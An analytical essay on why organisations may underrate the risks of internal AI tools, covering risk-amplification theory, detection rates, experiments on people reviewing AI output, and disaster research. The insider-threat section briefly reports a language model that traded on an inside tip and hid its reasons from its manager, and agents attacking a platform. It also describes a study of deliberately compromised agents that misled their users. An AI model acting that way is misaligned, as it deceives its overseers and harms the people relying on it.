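Managers usually learn about harm from other people. The social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988, describes how such information changes on its way. They borrowed from communications theory the idea that each transmitter of a message strengthens some signals and weakens others. The framework's transmitters, or "stations", include scientists, risk managers, the news media, public agencies and networks of friends and colleagues. Each station takes in only some of the information, interprets it and judges its importance before passing it on.

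People's responses to what they have heard can then do damage of their own. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues compare such effects to ripples spreading from a stone dropped in a pond.

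Researchers have studied amplification more than attenuation, the other half of the framework, in which concern shrinks as information passes from station to station. Besides radon, Kasperson and colleagues give the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins (cancer-causing mould toxins) in peanut butter. They consider some attenuation necessary, because nobody can attend to every danger, but warn that it can also lead people to do too little about a serious one. Direct experience can also reduce concern, since driving without an accident is reassuring. Staff who use an AI tool every day without seeing it fail may be reassured in the same way, even if it fails where they do not look.

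Attenuation can begin with the risk assessment. In 1984 the United States Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about them, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. Politicians, journalists and the public then heard about the risk from food and water but not from the air. A risk form that lists the 12 recruiters but not the 20,000 applicants could mislead a company's risk committee in a similar way.

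Roger and Jeanne Kasperson later called heavily attenuated dangers "hidden hazards" and gave several reasons why they stay hidden. Some build up slowly and spread their effects so widely that no single event attracts attention. Others affect people at the margins of society, out of sight of those at its centre. Some stay hidden because widely shared values make the benefits seem large and the harms small. The Kaspersons were writing about whole societies, but the same reasons could apply within a company. Applicants rejected by an AI tool have no voice in the company, and managers committed to efficiency may track the hours the tool saves more carefully than the harm it does to people.

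### Criticisms of the framework

Critics often object that the framework is hard to test. A supporter can call it amplification when the public worries more than experts think it should, and attenuation when the public worries less, so no level of concern would count as evidence against the framework. Kasperson and colleagues also wrote that there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk, yet saying that people have exaggerated or played down a danger requires some estimate of it.

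Critics also find the framework's account of communication too simple. A research report from HSE (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, concludes that the framework raises useful questions but does not fully explain the effects of a varied media. According to the report, members of the public combine what experts tell them with their own experience and other sources, rather than receiving it passively. Pachur's reanalysis is a further difficulty because Kasperson and colleagues had cited the link between news coverage and estimates of causes of death to support their account of the media.

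Supporters of the social amplification of risk framework can reply that it was never meant to be a finished theory. Its originators called it "fledgling" in 1988, and Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, describe it as an umbrella for social, psychological and cultural theories of risk. Researchers can still test individual claims within it. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the hazards and events. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and their changes to the message amplified the perceived risk.

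This is a reasonable defence, but it gives little support to claims about attenuation in particular. A database of hazard events can only include events that someone recorded, and a chain experiment has to start with a message. Studies of the news, such as *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, 2025), which covers 20 years of risk reporting in the United States, have a similar limit. Harms that nobody noticed are the main concern with internal AI, and none of these methods can detect them. To study them, researchers would need an independent count of harms to compare with what people in the organisation know.

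### Correcting for unrecorded errors

Suppose a company runs two AI systems, one for internal use and one for customers. Customers complain when something goes wrong, so the company records most of the customer system's errors.

| | Internal system | Customer-facing system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors per year | 40 | 10 |
| Share the company records | 10% | 80% |
| Recorded errors per year | 4 | 8 |

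Counting only known incidents makes the customer-facing system look twice as dangerous as the internal one, although the internal one causes four times as many harmful errors. With these error numbers, the ranking stays wrong as long as the company records less than 20% of the internal errors. A company can record only 10% without any cover-up, for example if staff notice 20 of the 40 internal errors and report five of those, and the risk department logs four of the reports.

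A manager could make this mistake without any psychological bias. She might remember every recorded incident, weigh them all equally and still rank the risks wrongly because the records are incomplete. Pachur suggests that people may misperceive risk because they lack information. In such a company, low visibility of harm would explain the low rating, but the remedy would be better data rather than training in how to think about risk.

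To correct the count, the company needs each system's detection rate, which is the share of the system's harmful errors that the company records. It should first remove complaints that turn out not to involve an error, then divide the number of recorded errors by the detection rate. This gives an estimated total of 40 errors for the internal system (4 ÷ 0.10) and 10 for the other (8 ÷ 0.80).

The company can estimate the detection rate by checking outputs itself. Suppose reviewers examine a random quarter of the internal system's outputs for the year and find ten harmful errors, which suggests about 40 in total. If only one of the ten is in the incident log, the detection rate is about 10%. This estimate is uncertain, because one more match would have doubled it to 20%. The reviewers may also miss errors, so the true total could be higher than 40. Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledge a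 similar problem in the official death records they used as the true figures, which probably undercount suicides.

The company has to estimate how much harm an average error does, as well as count the errors. The customer-facing system is more dangerous if its average error does more than four times as much harm as an internal one. The company also needs to know how many decisions each system makes when it is considering whether to use one more widely. If the internal system makes 100,000 decisions a year and the customer-facing system makes 1,000, their error rates are 0.04% and 1%, so expanding the customer-facing system would add more errors per decision.

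A short period without recorded incidents is poor evidence of safety when the detection rate is low. If the internal system makes ten harmful errors in a quarter and the company has an independent 10% chance of recording each one, there is a 35% chance that it records none. Better detection can also make a system look more dangerous. If the company raised the detection rate from 10% to 50%, recorded errors would rise from four to 20 a year with no change in the actual number.

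Errors in internal systems can be easy to detect. When a coding assistant writes a faulty function, an automated test may catch it within minutes, while a customer who gets wrong advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong.

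## Experiments with people who check AI output

People often feel in control of an internal AI tool because someone reviews its output. For example, a recruiter reads the CVs the tool recommends, or a programmer reads its code before using it. How much control this gives depends on the share of errors the reviewers catch. Researchers can measure that share by giving people AI output with known faults.

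In most of these experiments, people catch few of the AI's mistakes. There is less evidence on whether they also overestimate how many they catch, which the psychological explanation requires. The researchers usually decide how often the AI is wrong, so the results are better evidence about the people checking than about any particular model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people still have to notice the ones that remain.

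### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before people used language models at work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews their experiments. Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than necessary, and occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. In a typical experiment, participants steer a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. They miss failures of that system that they would probably catch if watching the gauges were their only task.

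Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error when people make decisions with the help of a machine. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a recruiter interviews an unsuitable candidate because the CV-screening tool ranked him first. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a recruiter overlooks a good candidate because the tool did not flag him.

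Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Teams were also susceptible to automation bias, so a second reviewer may not catch what the first one missed.

Much of this research involved equipment such as alarms and autopilots. A pilot can check an alarm against a gauge, but a recruiter has no similar way to check which candidates would have been good at the job.

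### Noticing faults in an AI agent's work

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 303 people worked with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web search. Most participants were experienced users, and 39% had IT or technical jobs. Each completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, preparing a medical report or replying to emails. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task so that it misled or harmed its user. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and, if so, what.

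Before the tasks, 96.4% of participants said they had moderate to very high confidence in their ability to identify problems with AI. When they saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong and 2.7% identified the problem correctly. With a reminder beside each of the agent's answers, 20% noticed something wrong. With an alert that interrupted their work, 25% noticed something wrong and 17.2% identified the problem.

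The 8.6% seems to be a share of tasks rather than people, because Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed a problem. It includes answers of "unsure", so it is generous. Every agent was compromised, so the study cannot show how often people would suspect a sound one. The comparison between warnings also needs some caution, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their methods but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their results.

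Participants' comments suggest why they missed so much. One trusted the AI's logic and looked only for simple syntax errors. Another "only checked the first few things" and trusted the rest if those were right. This saves time but is a weak test when errors are rare. If one item in a list of 20 is wrong, someone who checks only the first three has a 15% chance of finding it. A teacher who used to think that AI output needed double or triple checking wrote that "this was just fine", although every agent in the study was compromised.

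### Following biased hiring recommendations

In the CV-screening example, the recruiters miss good candidates because they never open their CVs. An experiment at the University of Washington gives some idea of what might happen if they opened every CV. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for interview and analysed 1,526 of their decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the CVs described similarly qualified men. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations suggested that two of these men were White and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him.

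Participants first chose without AI, then made three more decisions with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For the moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues measured how often real language models favoured White candidates and used that rate, or the same rate in favour of the other group. In the severe conditions, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Since participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, they always chose more from one group. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

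| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | Estimated probability that participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and followed the severe bias about nine times in ten. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) suggests, from the remaining gap, that people may recognise severe bias, but not enough to cancel it.

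The four men were about equally good, however, so following the AI's recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie. One set of candidates also could not prove that the AI was biased, because a fair tool picking two of the four at random would pick both White candidates one time in six. The bias becomes clear only over many decisions, so a recruiter who reviews one shortlist at a time may miss it, however carefully she reads. A compliance department that compares selection rates over a year could find it.

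Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to reduce stereotyped choices. The test is a sorting task that measures how strongly people associate racial groups with high or low status. For high-status jobs, participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. This result is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also did not clearly depend on what the AI recommended, so the test may have made people less inclined to stereotype without making them more critical of the AI.

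A low opinion of the AI only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who said its recommendations had not mattered to them changed their choices by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it ran against those stereotypes. They may have resisted the kind of bias they knew to look for. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding is better treated as a suggestion for further research.

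Most of these participants were not professional recruiters, but Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. Some received advice from a model that took gender and nationality into account, and others from a model that ignored both. The two groups followed the advice equally often. The experiment took place in 2023 and used a simple statistical model, but its participants were closer to the people who review such advice at work.

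The researchers had told these professionals that relying on the first model might lead them to discriminate. But that model was also the more accurate one in the researchers' tests, and participants were paid for picking good performers. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Telling reviewers about a fault may achieve little if they have a reason to accept the fault.

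### Poor detection and overconfidence

Reviewers who miss most errors give a company little control, but the company misjudges the risk only if it believes they catch more than they do. Suppose a tool makes *E* errors, reviewers catch a share *d* of them, and managers believe the share is *b*. Then (1 − *d*)*E* errors get through while managers expect (1 − *b*)*E*, so the true number is (1 − *d*)/(1 − *b*) times what they expect.

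If reviewers catch 20% of errors and managers believe they catch 60%, twice as many errors get through as managers expect. If reviewers catch 90% and managers believe they catch 99%, ten times as many get through as expected. A small overestimate therefore distorts managers' view of the risk most when they think review is almost perfect.

The study of 303 agent users has often striking results on detection, but its evidence on overconfidence is less conclusive. About a fifth of participants claimed no more than "moderate" confidence, which is not a prediction of how well they would do. Participants may also have been thinking of ordinary AI mistakes, such as invented facts, rather than compromised agents. To measure overconfidence properly, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how many of the three faults they expected to catch.

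Participants' confidence did not predict whether they noticed a problem. Those with high confidence noticed one 8.0% of the time and the others 8.9%, a difference well within chance. A company therefore can't find its best reviewers by asking who feels able to spot errors. Stronger warnings could also reassure people who still missed the problem. Many of these people trusted AI agents more afterwards, and one wrote that the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety". The warnings seem to have made these users feel more in control without giving them any more control.

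Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured confidence more directly. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions, many of which have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, people without the chatbot answered about 46% correctly. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and about 31% when it was wrong. Access raised their confidence even when the chatbot's answer was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) likewise found that wrong advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate.

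People misjudged how confident to be, but relying on the chatbot was reasonable in itself. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, they would gain from using it as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time.

These experiments measured the confidence of people who used or checked AI. In a company, the person who rates the risk is often a manager who relies on other people's checks. None of the experiments measured managers' predictions of how many errors their staff would catch, so the evidence that managers overestimate human review is indirect.

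### When review works

Reviewers do better when an error is easy to verify. In the study by Li and colleagues, alerts that interrupted people raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web. For travel bookings and email, where checking took more effort, the share rose only from 8–9% to 15%. Wilson and colleagues also cite research by Cao and Huang in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI when the task was easy.

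In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. This weakened the effect of faulty advice but did not remove it. The experiment did not test feedback separately from payment. Reviewers at work often get little feedback. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tests a tool that links AI answers about research papers to their evidence, notes that people seldom learn whether their edits improved accuracy.

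Giving reviewers more time should help, since people tend to defer to AI when they are hurried or overloaded, but it is not enough by itself. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. Reviewers who are given ten minutes instead of three may just read the same recommendation more carefully.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. With only the opening notice, technical professionals noticed problems in the agents' work 6.8% of the time and other users 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but the difference could be due to chance. Users who had had bad experiences with AI, or were unsure whether they had, noticed problems more often than those who had not (9.5% against 5.0%). Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who are better at solving unfamiliar problems were less likely to adopt wrong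 answers. Knowing how an AI tends to fail may help a reviewer more than knowing the subject, though these studies did not compare the two.

A company could also ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's output. The hiring experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, because participants who chose without recommendations favoured neither group. But none of the experiments tested whether people who decide first keep to their choice after seeing the AI's. Deciding first also uses up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

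The blind check of rejected CVs described earlier takes less work. Reading 400 of the 19,000 at three minutes each would take the recruiters 20 hours. If the tool has wrongly rejected 200 people, the sample will contain about four of them on average, and at least one with a probability of 98%. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, but enough to correct a manager who believes the tool has wrongly rejected nobody, provided the recruiters can recognise a good candidate.

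Demanding more from reviewers can backfire. *PaperTrail* describes a system that makes people engage with the evidence for a claim before they accept it, and warns that users will work around or abandon such a system if it takes too much effort. Feedback from participants suggested that this one did.

### Human oversight as a justification

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human review could make matters worse if review often fails. He examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from the machine's advice, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State, for example, lets agencies use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them.

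Green cites research into how people use algorithms to argue that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems. Once an agency has put a person in charge of the final decision, it may use an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable, and it has less reason to ask whether the algorithm is fit for the job. Green calls this a "false sense of security". When the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can also blame the official who failed to correct it.

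The argument applies fairly well to companies, and Green notes that much of his analysis holds outside government. A risk form that lowers a tool's rating because "a human reviews all outputs" counts review as a safeguard without any evidence of how many errors reviewers catch. The European Commission's approach to CV-screening tools avoids part of this problem, since such a tool can still be high-risk even if a recruiter can override its scores.

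Green's case has gaps. His survey shows what policies allow, but not that any agency adopted an algorithm it would have rejected without an oversight rule. Review also has purposes other than catching errors. Wilson and colleagues would keep people in hiring decisions despite their own results, because people can be flexible and can answer for their decisions.

Green does not want to abandon human oversight either. He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification. A company could apply the evidence requirement to its internal tools by planting errors and measuring how many its reviewers catch before it counts their work as a safeguard. A lower risk rating may be justified if they catch 90% of the errors, but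 if they catch 10%, the rating should be close to what it would be without a reviewer.

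## Field studies of how organisations come to overlook risk

The experiments on lottery tickets, causes of death and AI output tested individuals, but in a company several departments produce a risk rating through forms and meetings. The psychological explanation is weakest when it moves from individuals to organisations, because an organisation can either correct or spread a person's mistake.

Suppose five members of a risk committee each estimate how many good applicants the CV-screening tool wrongly rejects. The true number is 200, and each member's estimate is typically 50 too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the average of the five estimates will typically be off by about 22. But if all five take their figure from the head of recruitment, who believes it is 16, the average will be 16.

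Pearson and Clair (1998), in *Reframing Crisis Management*, found that psychological work on crises usually treats people's mental limits as inherent and looks to organisations to compensate for them. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe how decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. A company with 30 AI tools could correct this mistake if someone collected statistics on those tools and whoever rated the next one looked at them.

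### Managers who see risk as controllable

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed studies of managers and found that they do not follow decision theory, which prescribes weighing each possible outcome by its probability. Managers were quite insensitive to probability estimates, and their decisions depended heavily on which performance targets they were focusing on. They also distinguished sharply between gambling, where the odds are fixed, and taking business risks, where they believed skill and information could improve the odds. *Managerial Decision Making Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Riabacke, 2006) reports that 73% of the managers in Shapira's *Risk Taking* saw risk as controllable.

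Riabacke interviewed 12 managers at two Swedish forest companies. All 12 said that risk can be managed with correct information and enough knowledge and experience. Asked to rank six ways of responding to a risky problem, they put collecting more information first, and avoiding the risk and delegating the decision last. Yet only one said he tried to calculate risks, and many relied on intuition.

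These managers may well be right that they have some control. They can buy insurance, run a pilot or write a contract that makes the supplier bear part of the risk, and Riabacke did not measure how well such steps worked. He also did not select participants randomly, and says that the results do not generalise. Managers' statements about risk may also be a poor guide to what they do. Half of the 12 said they liked taking risks, but eight of the 11 who answered one question preferred a guaranteed 3 million kronor to an 80% chance of 4 million, which is worth 3.2 million on average.

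Managers' insensitivity to probabilities weakens the psychological explanation, because a feeling of control cannot lower an estimate of risk that a manager never made. A head of recruitment might give the screening tool the same risk rating whether it overlooked 2% or 25% of good applicants. If her main target is to fill vacancies quickly, she may never ask for the figure.

### Traders and a chart they could not influence

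In *Trading on illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) measured the illusion of control in 107 people at four investment banks. According to Alpha Architect (2014), 52 of them were traders, 40 managed traders and 15 were senior managers. Participants pressed keys that had no effect on a chart moving across a computer screen, then rated how much they had influenced it. Those who believed they had more influence earned less, and their managers rated their performance lower.

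According to a result from the study quoted on the blog Daily Speculations, the illusion was associated with lower pay and lower desk profits, but had no significant link with ratings of risk management, analytical ability or people skills. Of these outcomes, risk management is the most relevant to misjudged danger. Either the illusion did not affect how these traders handled risk, or their managers' ratings were too crude to show it. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since traders who are losing money may have more need to feel in control.

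Other experiments are a reason to be cautious about the illusion itself. *Click'n'Roll* reports that economists have found little or no evidence for it, and its own experiment found none when participants took control of how a gamble played out.

The trader study shows that professionals differ in how much control they imagine they have, and that these differences may matter at work. But it compared individuals, and a bank also has risk limits and a department that enforces them. The study did not test whether banks whose traders overestimate their control set looser limits.

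### Warnings that nobody puts together

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner examined public inquiries into three major disasters and found that each had an incubation period, in which problems accumulated unnoticed.

Incubation begins with a shared belief about what is dangerous and which precautions are enough. Then events occur that do not fit this belief. People overlook them because a more obvious problem has their attention, because a complaint comes from an outsider, or because each person holds only a fragment of the information. Turner's later work, as Ansell summarises it in *Disaster Incubation*, adds that bad news may not reach senior managers and that a warning may fit none of the organisation's categories. Finally, an event sets off the disaster and discredits the shared belief.

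The same could happen at the company with the screening tool, where management believes that recruiters control the shortlist. A department head notices that this year's candidates are weaker. The IT helpdesk hears that the tool misreads two-column CVs. A rejected applicant writes to customer services, and an employee mentions that an excellent former colleague did not get an interview.

Suppose the company initially puts the chance that the tool has a serious fault at 10%, and each of these signs is twice as likely if the tool has such a fault as if it does not. Any one sign raises the chance to 18%, which may not seem worth acting on. All four, if they are independent, raise it to 64%. If four departments each see only one sign, they can therefore all act reasonably while the company misses a probable fault.

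Turner's inquiries did not involve AI. Incubation would also be hard to observe in current AI use, since by definition nobody has yet connected the signs. A company could look for it by sending every complaint, helpdesk request and odd result about a tool to the same person.

### Damage that becomes normal

In January 1986 a seal in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets failed, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching, and called what she found the normalisation of deviance.

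Organisations can come to accept more risk in small steps, without anyone knowingly taking a gamble. Space shuttle engineers find something that departs from the standard, such as a scorched seal. They investigate, find reasons to consider the damage tolerable, and approve the next flight. When the shuttle returns safely, this seems to confirm their analysis, and that amount of damage becomes normal. They then compare the next, slightly worse case with this new normal rather than with the original standard. According to Ansell's summary of Vaughan, professional and managerial cultures make such assumptions seem legitimate, and dividing information between departments reinforces them.

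Estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, according to Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped to investigate the *Challenger* accident. A reader quotes him in a comment on Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies*. Shuttles had completed 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last launch, but this record could do little to settle the disagreement. The chance of 24 safe missions in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

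This gap between engineers and managers is the opposite of what a simple version of the psychological explanation predicts. In the New Zealand driving study, the people at the wheel gave the lowest risk ratings, but at NASA the engineers who worked on the machine gave the highest estimates. The engineers knew more about its faults, and that knowledge may have outweighed any feeling of control. Managers may also have had reasons to quote a reassuring figure.

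In the screening example, the company might require its recruiters to read every CV that scores just below the cut. In a busy week they skip this, and nobody complains. They start to read only a sample, and eventually none, while the compliance department still counts the rule as a safeguard. Ansell describes a similar pattern in Scott Snook's study of a friendly-fire incident in Iraq, where groups adopted practices that worked for them locally but conflicted with wider standards. The recruiters would have even less reason for confidence than NASA's managers, because a wrongly rejected applicant is easier to miss than a lost shuttle.

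The closest observation of this among AI users comes from the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which one teacher stopped thinking that AI output needed double checking. That one person changed their mind during three tasks is only weak evidence that a whole department would lower its standards over months or years.

### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss is an event that ended well only because of luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

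In further experiments, two groups saw the same data on failures, but only one also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often, because the danger felt smaller to them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less careful when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more careful when they saw it as one that almost did.

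An equivalent in internal AI use would be an assistant that puts one client's figures into an email to another client, and an employee who catches the error only because they happen to reread the email before sending it. The company could record this as proof that human review works, or as a leak that only luck prevented. To decide which, it can find out how often employees reread such emails. If they reread one in five, and always spot the error when they do, they miss an average of four leaks for each one they catch.

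Researchers could easily adapt Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, which did not ask participants about AI, to test how managers judge an AI tool. They would show two groups of managers the same error rate for the tool, have one group also read about errors that staff had caught by chance, and ask both groups to decide how much checking the tool needs.

### The problem of hindsight

An inquiry works backwards from a disaster, so its investigators know which warnings mattered. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, notes that such signals become "painfully clear in hindsight". Ignoring warnings would not predict disaster if it were equally common in organisations with and without disasters, for example if nine out of ten in each group did it. Turner's three inquiries cannot rule this out because they include only organisations that had disasters.

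The safety magazine SHP reports that the London Underground had recorded some 800 fires before the one at King's Cross station that killed 31 people in 1987. A manager in 1986 could have taken those fires as evidence that such fires stay small, though in hindsight they look like warnings. He would still have been wrong to feel sure, because even 800 fires without a disaster on that scale are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of up to about 1 in 270 that the next fire causes one.

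Near-miss experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide what each group is told and then compare the groups. But they test individuals, so the best-controlled evidence is about people who decide alone. Much of the evidence about whole organisations comes from disasters, studied by investigators who already knew how events had ended.

### Trusting a system as one trusts an employee

An organisation may also underrate the risk of its internal AI because it trusts what it has let in. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply personnel security, the protection of organisations against their own staff, to AI systems. They define an insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that this definition fits AI equally well. The organisation shows its trust by giving access to data, money and systems, and this access also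 makes an insider dangerous.

The comparison works well for access. Employees tend to accumulate access rights, for example because nobody cancels their old ones when they change roles. An AI system often has wide access from the start because companies use AI to process large volumes of information, and a manager may extend that access when the system cannot finish a task without new permissions.

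Capable insiders hide what they do, so organisations also underestimate how much harm goes undetected and, as Martin and Mercer put it, "mistake the absence of evidence for evidence of absence". They argue that few cases of AI insiders had come to light because nobody was actively looking. Several of their examples come from experiments, including one in which a language model traded on an inside tip and hid its reasons from its manager. They were writing before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

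Vetting and deterrence apply less well to AI systems. An employer can check an applicant's identity, work history and criminal record, and can make staff afraid of being caught. AI systems have no criminal records at present, and Martin and Mercer would aim deterrence at outsiders who might manipulate the system. It is also unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. AI is easier to vet in one respect, because a company can put a model through thousands of trial tasks before giving it access and repeat them after every update.

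The comparison has a bigger gap for ordinary organisations, because most of the harm they need to worry about involves no betrayal. A screening tool that misreads two-column CVs is more like an incompetent employee than a spy. Martin and Mercer would judge both people and AI systems on competence, along with good intentions, integrity and consistency. But they argue by analogy and do not measure whether organisations trust AI more once they use it internally.

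### Explanations that need no misperception

A company may give its internal AI a low risk rating, or few safeguards, even when its managers see the danger clearly. Commercial pressure is one possible reason. Martin and Mercer think that many organisations fear missing out on the savings that AI offers. *The True Character of Risk* (Risk Management Magazine, 2016) describes an extreme case, the energy company Enron, which put deals before caution. Enron had a much-praised risk unit, but executives admitted after the company collapsed that they had routinely ignored the unit's analyses, so better risk perception among the analysts would not have helped.

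Another reason is that the savings from an AI tool may go to one department while the harm falls elsewhere. Suppose the screening tool saves the recruitment department £40,000 a year but wrongly rejects 200 people. Each wrongful rejection costs the applicant and the company a combined £500 on average, or £100,000 in all. If the department bears only a tenth of that cost, it gains £30,000 from a tool that loses £60,000 overall. The head of recruitment could know all these figures and still want to keep the tool.

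Pearson and Clair write that some financial analysts could call Exxon's handling of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill a success, because the company could afford the costs and preparations such as double-hulled ships might have cost more. A company that made this calculation in advance would have had little financial reason to prevent the spill, though the example does not show that Exxon did so.

Liability could have a similar effect. A company that sells a faulty product may have to compensate its customers, so its lawyers examine products closely. Internal tools have no customers who could sue. If liability explains why products get more scrutiny than internal tools, then internal tools that expose the company to lawsuits, such as those used in hiring, should get more scrutiny than equally harmful ones that do not. A sense of control alone would not predict this second difference.

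Managers may also risk a larger loss to avoid a certain one. In Riabacke's study, nine of 11 managers preferred an 80% chance of losing 4 million kronor to a certain loss of 3 million, although the average loss from the gamble is 3.2 million. Checking AI output is a certain expense and the harm it prevents is uncertain, so a manager with these preferences might skip the checks without underestimating the risk. The study's choices were hypothetical, and very few people took part.

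### Telling a misperceived risk from an accepted one

A company can start by asking managers to predict how often an AI tool makes mistakes. For example, before recruiters do a blind check of the CVs a hiring tool rejected, the head of recruitment would predict how many good applicants they will find, with a reward for accuracy. A prediction far below the result would suggest that she had misjudged the risk, while an accurate one would suggest that she had knowingly accepted it.

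The manager may also have made no prediction. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) observes that people doing routine work rarely think about hazards in advance, so that "they run risks, but they do not take them". A manager who never thought about a risk has neither underestimated nor accepted it. Documents from before the decision may show whether a warning reached her and whether she discussed it.

Her reaction to the true figure is harder to interpret. If she adds safeguards after learning that the tool misses 200 people, she may have been unaware of the danger. But she may have already known, and be acting only because a written figure makes it harder to claim she didn't. The company could test these explanations by charging some departments for their tools' errors and giving others only the error figures. If the charge leads to more safeguards while managers' estimates stay the same, incentives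 are a better explanation than misperception.

Incentives can also cause misperception. A department that benefits from a tool has little reason to spend 20 hours finding out whom the tool wrongly rejects, and its manager may then sincerely believe that there are few such people. Proving that she underestimates the risk would therefore not prove that her feeling of control is the cause. To test that, researchers would need to run the experiment proposed earlier, which varies only who will run the tool, and keep the savings and legal exposure the same in both groups.

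## Surveys of how firms rate and see their own AI use

The psychological explanation rests on the claim that organisations rate internal AI use as low risk. Surveys of financial firms give this some support, but they show more about where firms use AI and how much it matters to the business than about how risky firms think it is.

### Why firms start with internal uses

At the banking panel covered by CIO Dive, EY's Mudit Gupta described productivity uses as low-risk. Chandra Kapireddy, who heads analytics and AI at the US bank Truist, said the most popular use was extracting knowledge, which he also called "really low risk" because "the data is already out there". That is a reason to worry less about leaks, but an assistant can still give a wrong answer from data that everyone is allowed to see.

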